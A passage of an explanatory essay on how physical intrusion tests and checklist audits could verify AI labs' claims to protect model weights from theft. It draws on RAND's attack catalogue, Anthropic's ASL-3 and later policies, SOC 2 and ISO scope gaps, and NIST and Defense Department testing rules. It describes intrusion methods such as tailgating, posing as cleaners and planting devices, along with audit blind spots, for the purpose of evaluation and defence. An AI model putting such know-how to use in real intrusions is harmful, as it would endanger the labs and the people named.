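# What physical intrusion tests can show about AI labs' security claims

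## What do AI labs claim about keeping intruders out?

A physical intrusion test is an authorised attempt to reach a protected place or object by entering in person, deceiving the people around it, or both. Companies and governments use these tests to learn whether their guards, locks and staff would stop a real intruder. AI labs, the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence systems, are newer candidates for such testing. The labs say publicly that they protect their models from theft, but outsiders have little evidence besides those statements and certificates from auditors who check lists of controls.

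How much a physical intrusion test could add depends on what a lab has claimed. A security claim is a lab's public statement that it protects named assets against named kinds of attacker. Some claims only list equipment. Others commit the lab to stopping a particular kind of thief, and an intrusion test checks these far more directly.

### What a thief would be after

The AI model behind a chatbot is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, which computers adjust repeatedly during training until the model performs well. Anyone who copies the finished weights can run the model without its owner. RAND (2024), an American non-profit research organisation, identified the weights as the asset to guard in its study of AI theft, largely because stealing them saves the expense of training. Training GPT-4, an OpenAI model, reportedly cost $78 million, and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200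 million. Besides the weights, a thief needs only computing power to run the model, which RAND in 2024 put at under half a US cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words), and the model's architecture, the arrangement of its parts, which the thief may be able to work out from the weights.

Labs also have a safety reason to protect their model weights. A lab that serves its model over the internet can refuse dangerous requests, watch for abuse and close accounts. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, points out in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that a thief running stolen weights on other machines escapes all of these controls. The lab also cannot recall the stolen copy. RAND counted at least one case by early 2024, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly.

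RAND lists five settings where the weights need protection: training, research on finished models, the lab's own internal use, service to the public, and installations that another organisation runs on its own premises. The buildings involved are mostly data centres, many of which belong to a compute provider (the cloud or data centre company whose machines the lab uses). Staff laptops and workstations may also hold copies. RAND's recommendations do not confine weights to servers until the second of its five levels.

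*Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, an online post critical of the company, argues that if customers can use Claude in many regions of Google's, Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds, the weights are probably stored in many ordinary data centres belonging to all three. The inference is reasonable but not certain, since a provider can sell a service in one region and do the computing in another.

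Physical security matters even though much of the theft of model weights might happen over a network. RAND holds that in most cases physical access to a system leads to access to the information on it, even when that information is encrypted, because an intruder can leave behind a device or program that waits for a legitimate user to log in. An office that holds no weights may still be worth entering for its laptops and its network. Anthropic likewise lists physical attacks among the ways to gain initial access, before an attacker widens that access and copies data out. RAND cites a figure that almost 12 per cent of more than 20,000 publicly reported US data breaches had some physical element, but warns that the underlying definition may differ from its own.

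### RAND's attackers and levels

Much of the vocabulary in this area comes from the same RAND study. Its researchers interviewed 32 people, fourteen of them senior staff at frontier AI companies, and reviewed published records of real attacks. From these they catalogued 38 attack vectors, meaning distinct ways for an attacker to get closer to the weights. They included a vector if they found a successful real-world case, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts vouched for non-public cases.

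Seven of the 38 come under unauthorised physical access, and RAND attaches examples to them:

- Direct access to sensitive machines, whether by burglary, by pretext or by arriving as a cleaner or repair worker. Attackers posing as overnight janitors planted keystroke recorders at Sumitomo Mitsui Bank in London, hoping to steal hundreds of millions of pounds.
- Leaving a portable device where an employee will find it and plug it in. The infection that hit the US Department of Defense in 2008 came from a device that someone had found in a car park on a base in the Middle East.
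- Reaching staff devices somewhere else, such as a home, a hotel room or an airport.
- Defeating the digital side of physical security: electronic locks, cameras and alarms.
- Overcoming the protections built into specialised security hardware.
- Armed break-in. Attackers at a Chicago data centre incapacitated the guard and carried off server equipment, in the fourth break-in there in two years.
- Military takeover, as when soldiers entered data centres across Myanmar on the day of the 2021 coup.

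An authorised tester could imitate the early entries on this list, but hardly the last two. Testers who work by deception also use methods from other parts of the catalogue. RAND puts social engineering (getting a person to grant access or information by deception) under stolen credentials, and has a separate category for human intelligence, which includes bribery, extortion and placing an agent in a job at the target. RAND adds that an adversary who wants an employee's help can pose as someone whose cause the employee already supports.

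RAND also sorts attackers into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, and defines a security level for each. Its benchmarks for these levels include physical measures, and each level also contains all the benchmarks of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should likely thwart | Physical measures added | Physical testing added |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs (OC1) | Reliance on cloud providers' data centres | None |
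| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic or moderate efforts (OC2) | Guarded data centres, restricted and logged visits, office security | None specific to buildings |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, terrorists, insiders (OC3) | Guards or locks at all times, sweeps for intruders and unauthorised devices | Penetration testing of physical access and facilities |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions (OC4) | More guarding, meticulous logs of all access, no devices near the weights | Red-teaming of physical security |
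| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states (OC5) | Supervised access for everyone, rigorous device inspections | None beyond SL4 |

Red-teaming here means playing the attacker against a defender, usually with more freedom than in a penetration test. RAND words SL5 more cautiously than the other security levels, describing a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart the operations that level covers. In 2024, RAND judged SL5 out of reach for the time being.

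When a lab uses these terms, its claims carry the same uncertainty as the terms themselves. RAND calls its benchmarks "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". Its experts scored how feasible each attack vector was for each class of attacker, assuming the target was an average technology company with only widely available defences. They mostly agreed on the digital vectors, but their answers varied widely on physical access and human intelligence, which RAND notes academics seldom study. This is a fair argument for testing, because when experienced people disagree about whether an attack would work, we can learn more from a trial than from another round of opinion. RAND also stresses that strength in one category does not make up for a gap in another, and it gives physical access as one of its examples.

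### Anthropic's claim of May 2025

Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy calls for stronger safeguards as models gain more dangerous capabilities. OpenAI published a similar document, the Preparedness Framework, that December. RAND reviewed such policies in 2024 and said they had not yet set out concrete plans for security measures.

Anthropic has reissued its policy many times since, and the versions show how one claim changed. Anthropic stated that claim most fully in May 2025, when it released the model Claude Opus 4. It could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make biological or similar weapons, so as a precaution it switched on the protections it calls AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. The security half of the standard requires the company to be "highly protected against most attackers'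 attempts at stealing model weights".

Anthropic defines "most attackers" to include hacktivists, criminal hacking groups, organised cybercrime, terrorist organisations, corporate espionage teams, its own employees, and state-sponsored programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. It excludes state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, and roughly ten non-state groups with comparable resources that can build new attacks on undiscovered software flaws. It also excludes insiders whom a state has compromised and sophisticated insiders, meaning people who have or can request access to systems that process the weights. According to Anthropic's change log for the policy, the revision of 14 May 2025 added sophisticated insiders to a footnote that had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Who should count as an insider is disputed, but RAND's SL3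 covers insider threats without this exception, so ASL-3 is not equivalent to SL3 despite the matching number.

Physical attack is the third of six attack vectors in the report. Anthropic describes it as "breaching office locations to steal devices or place surveillance implants", and includes coercing employees to assist. It also lists theft of a laptop or phone under the compromise of employee devices. Offices are the only places Anthropic names in the physical vector. It refers to data centres only indirectly, when it mentions attacks on cloud infrastructure providers as a supply chain risk.

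Anthropic describes its defences against physical attacks in one sentence, which lists "layered office security, monitoring, and guest management" and procedures for destroying storage media securely. It says far more about its digital controls, some of which would also hinder a burglar. Under its two-party control, an employee who needs access to the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission then expires. Limits on outgoing data are meant to make it hard to move a file as large as a model's weights unnoticed, though Anthropic called its version of these preliminary. If all this works, an intruder who steals a researcher's laptop from the office would still be far from obtaining the weights. Anthropic seems to rely more on these controls than on office security, which is sensible, but it means that a tester who gets into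 the office has not yet shown that the weights were in danger.

The claims are less clear for compute providers' buildings. Anthropic requires partners to have equivalent security controls, and lists as examples multi-factor authentication, code review, role-based access, integrity checks, logical separation, insider threat protections, audit logs, penetration testing and access approvals. The list is open-ended, but it doesn't mention guards, locks or cameras. The critical post about Anthropic's commitments calls it unlikely that Anthropic can see camera footage or tamper-proof records of who physically reached the machines that run Claude. That is an outsider's guess, and large cloud companies may well guard their data centers better than any lab guards its offices. The difficulty for the public is that Anthropic makes the promise while another company controls access to the buildings.

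Anthropic predicted that the first implementation of the package would "almost certainly not be perfect" and wrote that it was not declaring "total assurance".

### The wording in late 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic completely rewrote the policy as version 3.0, and by May it had reached version 3.3. The rewrite introduced Risk Reports, which describe the dangers of current models and the measures against them, and the Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists planned improvements. Anthropic describes these improvements as "not hard commitments but rather public goals".

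In 2025, the phrase about most attackers described a standard that a model's safeguards had to meet. In a passage of the roadmap dated February 2026, Anthropic uses it to describe a goal that it hopes and expects its measures will continue to meet, and adds that "we cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers". One can defend this as candour, since attackers adapt and no honest security team would guarantee results against methods that nobody has invented yet. Anthropic does still promise to keep its protections at least as rigorous as they were. However, outsiders would find it harder to hold a company to that promise than to one about results, and a successful intrusion would not by itself show that Anthropic had broken it.

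The roadmap has a more uneven history on building security. Anthropic's *Previous goals*, an archive of completed and superseded targets, includes a February 2026 plan for a very small mock research environment under extreme security, with isolated networks, a few controlled remote connections and "commensurate physical security controls". On 19 October 2026 Anthropic reported that it had broadly achieved the substance of the project. Most of the effort had gone into measuring how much isolation reduces productivity, and the work "did not focus on commensurate physical security controls, in favor of other work". The same day Anthropic added data centre physical security to a list of improvements due by 1 July 2027, because, it said, this matters more as it builds its own data centres. It aims to complete a "strong majority" of that list, so it could meet its target and still leave some items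 undone.

Anthropic's job adverts add some detail. In the undated *Lead, Data Center Security Operations (North America)*, the company looks for someone to run physical security across sites it owns and sites where it rents space from an operator, within a function "still in build mode". In *Data Center Physical Security Lead*, it wants someone to design defences for all the data centres built to its specification "against sophisticated and well-resourced adversaries", which sounds like a tougher opponent than the ones ASL-3 covers. Adverts describe ambitions and don't commit the company to anything, but these show that Anthropic was hiring people to write its data centre security rules when its claim about weight theft had been public for a while.

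Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a further statement about security at the end of November 2026 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay that proposes principles for AI legislation and describes steps Anthropic had taken on its own. According to the passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Anthropic delayed its next model's pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) by at least six weeks, from November to January. It did so mainly to improve "the security guarding its model weights" and the model's alignment (how well its behaviour matches what its makers intend). Amodei writes that no incident, or credible concern about one, prompted the decision.

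This is stronger evidence than a policy document because Anthropic gave up time in a close race for it. It is also an acknowledgement that Anthropic's security in autumn 2026 fell short of what the company wanted for its next model. The passage does not specify how much of the extra work concerns networks and how much concerns buildings.

### Four kinds of claim

These statements are easier to judge when sorted by type. Some are claims only that a control exists, such as "guest management" or the ASL-3 report's remark that Anthropic had put in place more than 100 new controls. A visitor with a checklist could confirm such a claim in an afternoon.

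A further claim is that a control operates, for example that the receptionist checks every guest, including one who arrives late on a Friday with a plausible story. To support this claim, Anthropic relies on several certificates and on a plan for sample-based audits of whether its controls work in practice. In the same report, Anthropic lists "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among its remaining tasks. Every large organisation has such exceptions, and an intruder would want to start with them.

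The claim to be highly protected against most attackers differs from the others because it specifies the opponent. This kind of claim is the most informative and the hardest to make precise. Anthropic defines "most attackers" with some care but gives no figure for "highly protected", such as a success rate, a cost to the attacker or a length of time that the defences should hold. RAND's "can likely thwart" is no more exact, so two people could watch the same successful break-in and disagree about whether it refuted the claim.

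Finally, a lab may claim that it would notice an intrusion. Anthropic's 2025 report mentions central logs, automated alerts and decoys to catch intruders. In the roadmap, Anthropic aims to reach an "eyes on everything" state by January 2027, with AI systems searching the records of its development work for suspicious behaviour by people and AI models.

A 2026 case shows why a lab's ability to detect intruders should be assessed separately from its speed of response. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* covers a risk report in which Anthropic disclosed that a few contractors at data-labelling companies had exploited a flaw to obtain an access key. They used it on models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, then among Anthropic's most capable. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, but it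 learned from an outside tip, after the route had been open for several weeks. Nobody took any weights, and nobody had to enter a building. Response time alone would have made Anthropic's defences look better than they were, and the same could happen with a physical intrusion.

One of these claims can be true of a lab while another is false. Cameras may record reliably with nobody watching the screens, and a strong door may delay an intruder for an hour without raising an alarm. Trying to walk in gives the most direct evidence about whether a lab resists and notices intruders, and Anthropic's published wording is least precise on those two points.

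### What Anthropic has published about testing its premises

RAND's benchmarks call for penetration testing of physical access at SL3 and above. In October 2024, Anthropic published a non-binding description of its planned ASL-3 safeguards, in which it said it intended to "regularly sweep physical premises for intruders and conduct physical security red-teaming".

According to the report that followed seven months later, Anthropic used red team exercises to simulate attacks and find overlooked weaknesses. Outside auditors examined the early design of its ASL-3 controls and made suggestions that Anthropic calls important but does not list. The standard itself calls for periodic, independent and broadly scoped tests by recognised experts. Anthropic writes that its hired attackers "probe our infrastructure and product for weaknesses", but the report contains no account of anyone trying to enter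 an Anthropic office or server hall, and no result from such an attempt. It also does not make clear whether the red-teaming planned in 2024 took place.

Labs have a legitimate reason to say little about intrusion tests. An account of how a tester got in is useful to a thief until the lab has fixed every weakness it describes, and sometimes afterwards. Anthropic says that it redacts its public roadmap partly for this reason, and that its full-time employees, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a role in overseeing the company, receive the complete version. RAND accepts that labs hold security information they cannot responsibly share, but argues that policymakers need some shared understanding of how a lab's measures translate into actual security.

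Anthropic has shown elsewhere that a lab can publish test results while keeping its methods secret. In October 2026 it reported on an automated system for attacking the filters that stop its models from helping with biological weapons. The system beat the best human attacker in 23 of 24 comparisons and tied in the other. Anthropic published those figures but not the attacks. The roadmap updates contain no comparable figure for a reception desk, a badge reader or a data centre gate.

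## What does a checklist audit see, and what does it miss?

Anthropic has published no results from physical intrusion tests, but its 2025 report on ASL-3 lists four certificates: SOC 2 Type 2, CSA STAR Level 2, ISO 27001 and ISO 42001. All four come from checklist audits, in which an outside examiner checks whether listed controls exist and operate. OpenAI and Google also advertise SOC 2 and ISO 27001 for products they sell to businesses. For many customers, these certificates are the only independent evidence about a lab's security, and their value as evidence depends on what the examiner did.

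### What the auditor signs

The AICPA, the American professional body for certified public accountants, created SOC 2 for companies that hold other companies' data. The company describes a system, lists the controls that protect it, and asserts in writing that these controls meet the AICPA's criteria. It must cover the security criteria and can add others, such as availability or privacy. An accounting firm, which the company selects and pays, then tests the assertion and signs an opinion on it. The criteria describe outcomes, such as limiting physical access to facilities and other sensitive places to authorised people, and the company decides whether to achieve this with badges, guards or keys.

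In a SOC 2 Type 1 report, the auditor judges the design of the controls on a single date, so a company could get one the same week it installs its badge readers. In a Type 2 report, the auditor also judges whether the controls worked over a period, usually three to twelve months, and lists each test and its result. Anthropic has a Type 2 report, which is much more informative than a Type 1.

ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. An organisation that wants the certificate chooses which part of itself to certify, assesses its own risks there, and states which of the standard's 93 reference controls it uses and why it leaves any out. Fourteen of the 93 are physical. A certification body, paid by the organisation, reviews the documents, visits, and issues a certificate that lasts three years, with a shorter visit in each of the years between. The certificate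 is usually a page or two long, and it gives the scope but no test results.

ISO 42001 applies the same approach to managing AI. For CSA STAR Level 2, an auditor adds a set of cloud controls to a SOC 2 or ISO 27001 audit. Anthropic's four certificates overlap a good deal, so an outsider shouldn't count them as four separate checks of physical security.

The first thing to check in any of these documents is its scope. A SOC 2 report usually concerns customers' data in a named product, and the weights of an unreleased model in a research cluster may lie outside the system that the company chose to describe. Only someone with the full report can tell, and companies normally show it only to customers and prospective customers who sign a confidentiality agreement. *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), a survey of the main security standards by the Foundation for American Innovation,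 a US think tank, lists gaps in those standards, including that they do not define model weights and checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training) as critical data. The survey finds many of the standards' controls directly applicable to ordinary data centres and offices, but the standards were not written with AI training sites in mind.

### One door in an audit

Suppose a lab keeps its researchers on one floor of a shared office building. Under one of its listed controls, only approved staff may enter the floor, each with a personal badge, and the facilities team cancels the badge within one working day of somebody leaving the company. In a Type 2 examination, an auditor would typically test this control as follows.

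1. The auditor reads the access policy and compares it with the control as the lab listed it. The policy should state who approves a badge, how quickly the facilities team cancels one and who reviews the list of holders.
2. The auditor interviews the facilities manager about how this works in practice. Professional standards do not allow an auditor to conclude that a control operated on the strength of interviews alone.
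3. The auditor visits the floor, or joins a video call from it, sees the badge reader and watches somebody use it.
4. The auditor asks for complete lists of the people who joined and left during the period and draws a sample from each, often about 25 names from a long list. For each joiner there should be an approval. For each leaver, the auditor compares the leaving date in the personnel records with the moment when the system cancelled the badge.
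5. If two of the 25 leavers kept working badges for a week, the auditor records two exceptions and the lab adds an explanation. The auditor then decides whether the exceptions are serious enough to change the opinion. If they are not, the lab receives a clean opinion at the front of the report, with the two exceptions in a table much further back.

Access logs are good evidence about badges but much weaker evidence about the people who carry them, because the system records which badge was used, not who came in. When an employee opens the door and holds it for a stranger with a tray of coffees, the log gains one ordinary entry and has no record of the stranger for an auditor to sample. The logs can therefore be identical whether staff challenge every unfamiliar person or never challenge anyone.

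The same problem affects alarms. An auditor can confirm that the door has an alarm, that the lab pays a company to monitor it, and that somebody dealt with each alarm report in the sample. But if the alarm sounded and nobody wrote it up, the incident is not on the list the auditor sampled from.

Auditors also start from the controls that the company wrote down. A good auditor will ask whether those controls are enough to meet the criterion and may notice that none covers the loading bay, which a less curious auditor would leave untested. Auditors mostly examine controls one at a time, while an intruder can combine small weaknesses, such as an obliging receptionist, a spare badge in a drawer and an unlocked laptop. Few auditors would worry much about any one of these. Staff also generally know that the auditor is coming.

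### What audits do better

An audit is better than an intrusion test, however, at finding former employees with working badges. A tester who walks in behind an employee can get inside without discovering that forty former employees still have badges that open the door. In a Type 2 examination that covers a year, auditors may sample anyone who joined or left during that year, whereas a tester spends days or weeks at one or two sites. The audit also covers much more than doors, including background checks, backups, software changes, incident handling and supplier reviews. The auditors return every year, which gives the company a reason to fix the exceptions they found last time.

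An audit sample can miss rare failures. If one in ten people on a long list of leavers kept a working badge, a random sample of 25 would include at least one of them about 93 per cent of the time. If only one in fifty did, the chance would fall to about 40 per cent, and the auditor would more likely than not report no exceptions. That is acceptable for the auditor's opinion, which covers whether a control generally works, but a thief could get in with just one working badge.

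### Whose building did the auditor look at?

A lab's SOC 2 report can also leave out the building that matters most. The lab has to disclose any supplier whose controls it depends on, such as a compute provider, but its auditor may not test those controls. Under the inclusive method, the auditor does test them, which requires the supplier to cooperate and provide a written assertion. Under the carve-out method, the lab states what it assumes the supplier does, such as guarding the server halls, and the auditor does not test those controls. A large cloud company could hardly take part in every customer's audit, so labs that rent from one probably use the carve-out method.

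A lab's SOC 2 report can properly leave out the cloud company's controls, because the cloud company has its own report from its own auditor, and the lab is supposed to read it and follow up any problems. But an outsider then needs two reports to judge one server hall, and they may cover different months. The cloud company may also rent some of its space and leave the landlord's controls out of its report, and the landlord's guards may work for yet another firm. Every report could be clean and accurate even if no auditor checked who guards a particular door at night. The cloud company's auditor normally visits a selection of sites, and has no reason to pick the one where a lab keeps its weights.

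Under ISO 27001, a lab can similarly limit the scope of its certification to its headquarters and treat its data centres as suppliers, which the standard covers with controls on contracts and monitoring.

No cloud company's report will cover the data centres Anthropic is building for itself, so Anthropic will have to include them in its own audits or leave them unaudited. This arrangement might be easier for an outsider to follow, since one company would be responsible for both the security claims and the physical security.

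### Break-in tests in the rule books

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) includes break-in tests in SP 800-53, its catalogue of security controls for federal systems. They are the third of three optional enhancements to CA-8, the control for penetration testing. In the wording reproduced by myctrl.tools' *CA-8(3) Facility Penetration Testing*, the enhancement covers attempts to "bypass or circumvent controls associated with physical access points to the facility". NIST's guidance explains that testers can find critical weaknesses in the places where systems operate, and the organisation can then correct them.

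NIST lets each organisation choose how often physical intrusion attempts happen and whether to announce them, so an organisation could comply with one announced attempt every few years.

NIST also does not require most organisations to adopt the enhancement on facility testing, CA-8(3). It groups its controls into baselines, which are starting sets for systems whose failure would cause low, moderate or high harm. Open Security Architecture's *CA-08 Penetration Testing*, which reproduces the catalogue entry, marks CA-8 and its first enhancement, on independent testers, as part of the high baseline, but not CA-8(3). FedRAMP, the programme through which US agencies approve cloud services, has its own baselines, and the current ones appear to add red-team exercises for moderate and high systems but not facility tests. NIST's guidance allows an organisation to use physical testing to meet CA-8,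 but the organisation can also meet it without any.

Anthropic reports that its security programme incorporates standards from SP 800-53, but CA-8(3), the control for physical intrusion tests, is optional, so Anthropic may or may not have adopted it. The Foundation for American Innovation advises labs and data centre operators to start from the SP 800-53 high baseline until there is a standard for AI sites. A lab that followed this advice exactly would hire independent penetration testers but would not be required to test whether an intruder could get into its buildings.

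The US Defense Department has stricter rules for its own buildings. STIG Viewer's *Physical Penetration Testing* (2026), a republished item from the department's security checklist, applies to buildings with systems connected to the department's internal network. Inspectors look for "periodic, unannounced attempts to penetrate key computing facilities" and record a finding against any site that has not completed a test in the past twelve months. Results go to the site's commander. The checklist recommends using testers from outside the site, because staff won't recognise them and they can try deception. Field and mobile sites are exempt.

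The department grades the lack of a test as a low-severity finding. This seems to reflect a judgement that a missing test is less urgent than a missing lock, rather than indifference. That judgement is true but incomplete. The item still shows that a large organisation can put a yearly, unannounced break-in attempt on a checklist like any other control. An inspector who ticks it off learns that a test took place, but has to read the results to learn whether the testers got in.

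The federal government has started to write guidance specifically for AI data centres, starting with the computers. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a NIST draft numbered SP 800-239, lists model theft among the major threats to these sites but covers only the computing environment. It leaves the site perimeter, the building, the power and cooling equipment, the supply chain and the staff to a "correlative initiative", for which its introduction gives no date. The draft was open for public comment until 25 September 2026.

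Guo and Tomlinson explain in their introduction that from then on they use "AI data center" to mean only the computing environment, a limit that a reader could easily miss. A lab that says it follows NIST's guidance on AI data centre security could be telling the truth about its servers without saying anything about its fence.

The same paper describes traditional audits as snapshots of a single point in time and argues that AI data centres need automated, real-time logging. That description fits a Type 1 report better than a Type 2 report. More logging would help monitor the movement of data, but it would help with the stranger with the coffees only if the lab recorded people as well as badges, for instance by using cameras to count how many people walk through each time the door opens.

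### When the audit itself is in doubt

So far we have assumed that the auditor did the work. In March 2026 an anonymous author questioned that for several hundred companies. DeepDelver (2026), in *Delve*, wrote on behalf of a group of customers of Delve, a start-up whose software helps companies obtain SOC 2 reports, ISO 27001 certificates and similar documents. The group accused Delve of giving clients ready-made evidence, including minutes of board meetings that never happened, and of drafting auditors' conclusions before any independent review. It also accused the audit firms that Delve recommended of approving the results without proper checks. DeepDelver summarises the profession's rules as requiring an auditor to be independent of the company, design the tests and reach the conclusions, so on this account Delve had in effect audited its own clients.

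The allegations rest partly on a leaked Delve spreadsheet of client reports. WeMoral's *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker* gives the group's count that 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports shared the same standard text, and all 259 Type 2 reports carried the same auditor's conclusion word for word. WeMoral sells whistleblowing software, so it has an interest in the story. Some repetition is normal because auditors reuse standard wording. Identical test results at unrelated companies would be far harder to explain, and WeMoral reports that all 259 contained the same string of random keystrokes in place of test data.

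Delve denies the central charge. In its *Response to Misleading Claims*, it says that it does not produce fake evidence, that clients may choose their own auditors, and that reports can be expected to overlap when clients adopt the same controls. The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026) quotes the founders calling the affair "a targeted cyberattack from a malicious actor, not a whistleblower". According to a summary of press coverage by UDLAP, a Mexican university, Delve removed some audit firms from its network and offered clients free new audits, and one founder admitted that the company "grew too fast and fell short" of its own standards. Y Combinator, the start-up programme that had backed Delve, dropped it from its directory.

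The Tech reported that the founders were still publicly denying the allegations in April 2026. At least one civil suit names Delve as a defendant. The accusations are best treated as detailed, partly documented and unproven.

That suit, over a data breach at Mercor, also brings the affair closer to the AI labs. Mercor recruits contractors to help train AI models. Its clients have included OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *USA*. The suit also names Berrie AI, a software company that had obtained its compliance certification through Delve. None of this shows that a lab's own reports came through Delve, and the clients that Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* reports leaving are start-ups such as Lovable and Wispr Flow. But a lab that accepts a supplier's certificate is relying on an auditor it did not choose, just as its own customers do. IANS's *Delve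 Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) adds that if certificates prove flawed, the companies that relied on them may carry the legal risk.

Accountants have since tightened their own checks. Other accountants examine the work of firms in the AICPA's peer review programme once every three years, according to AICPA's *Peer Review Summary* (2025), so a careless firm could issue many reports between reviews. In May 2026 the AICPA warned reviewers that looking at a single SOC 2 file is often not enough. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* reports that a reviewer who sees an implausibly fast audit may now pull several files, often about five, and compare them for identical risk assessments, sample sizes and tests. The article does not mention Delve, but it describes the same pattern. "Some firms are leaning too heavily on third-party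 SOC platforms," the AICPA's Carl Mayes said.

A peer reviewer of this kind can confirm that the auditor pulled 25 badge records from the client, but will not go to the client's office to see whether employees hold the door for strangers.

Hiring someone to test a lab's physical security would not remove the problem of trust either. DeepDelver describes a trust page, the public web page where a company advertises its security, that Delve's software filled in before the client had done any work. The page listed a penetration test that, by DeepDelver's account, nobody had carried out. So when a lab says it tests its premises, an outsider has reason to ask who ran the test and whether anyone outside the lab saw the result.

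## What happens in an authorised intrusion test, and what does it measure?

NIST says an assessor can evaluate security by interviewing people, examining documents and records, or running a test, which means operating something under set conditions and comparing the actual result with the expected one. An audit of a badge system relies mostly on interviews and examination. NIST's *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* covers technical methods and omits the details of physical testing, but its general account of how to plan, run and follow up a test also applies to buildings.

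### From the claim to the retest

Suppose the lab from the previous section, whose researchers work on one floor of a shared office building, has claimed to keep out corporate spies. The lab and its testers first have to turn this claim into a question with a definite answer, such as whether an outsider can reach a researcher's desk during working hours and leave without anybody stopping them. If the lab only asks the testers to "test the building", they will come back with a list of weak doors, and the board still won't know whether the claim is true.

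The lab and the testers agree which attacker to imitate. A hacktivist with a few hours to spare would try different things from a spy with a month to prepare, so a lab that claims to stop the spy learns little from a test that imitates the hacktivist. In its catalogue entry on penetration testing, NIST has all parties agree the rules of engagement (written terms covering sites, dates, permitted acts and when to stop) before the test begins, and match them to the methods they expect real adversaries to use. NIST also describes the result as a measure of resistance within limits of time, resources and skill. If the testers fail to get in, that therefore means little until we know how many days they had and what the terms ruled out.

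Time is the hardest of these limits to get around, because a real attacker can take as long as necessary. A lab can partly compensate by giving the testers what a patient attacker would have found out, such as floor plans and the times of guard shift changes. NIST's standard method likewise starts from full knowledge of the system. A former employee or a cleaner might have the plans, though managers who dislike the result may object that no thief would.

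The lab also chooses a harmless way for the tester to prove they got in, such as leaving a numbered card on a desk or photographing the inside of a door. The tester should not copy model weights to show that a thief could, because the copy would itself be a leak. NIST describes covert tests that show the danger without causing harm by stopping at a set level of access, or when the next step could do damage. In a research office, a card is probably better than a photograph, which may capture somebody's whiteboard.

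During the attempt, the testers write down when they reach each door, whom they speak to and who challenges them. A coordinator at the lab, one of the few people who know about the test, collects the alarm records, camera footage and guards' notes for the same hours. Much of the test's value comes from comparing these records with the testers' notes. Suppose the testers reached the desk after passing four points where they should have attracted attention. A camera recorded them at the first, but nobody was watching the screen. An employee at the second thought they looked out of place and said nothing. A guard saw an alarm from the third and blamed a faulty door. At the fourth, a receptionist did report them, but a guard came up twenty minutes after they had left. Recording only that the testers got in would leave out four different faults that the lab needs to repair.

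The attempt ends when the testers reach the target, somebody detains them, the agreed time runs out or someone could get hurt. Testers usually carry a letter of authorisation to show anyone who stops them. If they are caught, the lab should treat that as a valid result and record the time and place.

The testers then report what they found, and NIST expects the analysis to cover the root causes of any weaknesses. The Defense Department checklist reproduced by STIG Viewer gives updated procedures and additional training as examples of corrective action. A lab can easily announce either, so the testers should return and try the same route again to check that the fix works.

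### Announced and unannounced tests

In an announced test, the staff know that testers are coming. NIST calls this overt testing and says it is cheaper, less risky and more common than covert testing, and that staff can learn by watching. For a building, an announced test can show whether a door locks properly, how long a barrier holds and whether an alarm reaches the guards' desk, but not how attentive the receptionist normally is.

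Only senior managers and the coordinator know about an unannounced test. NIST considers it a better guide to everyday security than an announced one, because staff are not on heightened alert. It takes longer and costs more, since the testers have to avoid attention. It also finds fewer weaknesses, because covert testers normally use the simplest one they can find and have little reason to look for others once inside. An unannounced entry can prove that there was a way in, but the report should not be taken as a complete list of them.

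According to NIST, some organisations appoint a trusted third party to check whether an alarm comes from the test before staff act on it. This is a sensible precaution, as armed police might otherwise confront a tester, but it means that the test normally stops before the police set out. If the lab relies on the police to deal with intruders, it learns when its staff would have called them, but not when they would have arrived.

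### Assumed entry and tabletop exercises

In an assumed-entry test, the lab lets the testers in, perhaps with a new employee's access, and sees what they can reach from there. The equivalent on a computer network is what NIST calls internal testing, where assessors act as a trusted insider or an attacker who has already got past the outer defences. They often start with an ordinary user's access and try to gain more.

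An assumed-entry test measures whether an intruder at a researcher's desk is anywhere near the weights, not how hard it is to get in. That may be the more important question at Anthropic, which seems to rely more on its digital controls than on its office doors. A lab that expects somebody to get into its offices eventually might reasonably buy this test first. But if it wants the same people to run an external test too, NIST advises running the external one first, so that the testers don't start it with knowledge an outsider would lack.

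In a tabletop exercise, people who know the site sit around a map or model and talk through an attack, without anyone attempting entry. Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory, teaches the method to people who protect nuclear facilities. Its *Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems* (2007) includes facility operators, security managers, guards and analysts in the group. They can consider attacks that nobody could safely stage, such as an armed raid helped by an employee. Sandia's instructors insist that the imagined attacker has only the abilities agreed in advance and must complete the whole mission, not just defeat one device. Testers who enter real buildings should follow the same rules.

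A tabletop exercise tests whether the plan makes sense. It can reveal, for example, that the guards and the facilities team each expect the other to call the police. But it relies on informed opinion, so it can't show whether the guards would follow the plan.

### Mock attacks on nuclear plants

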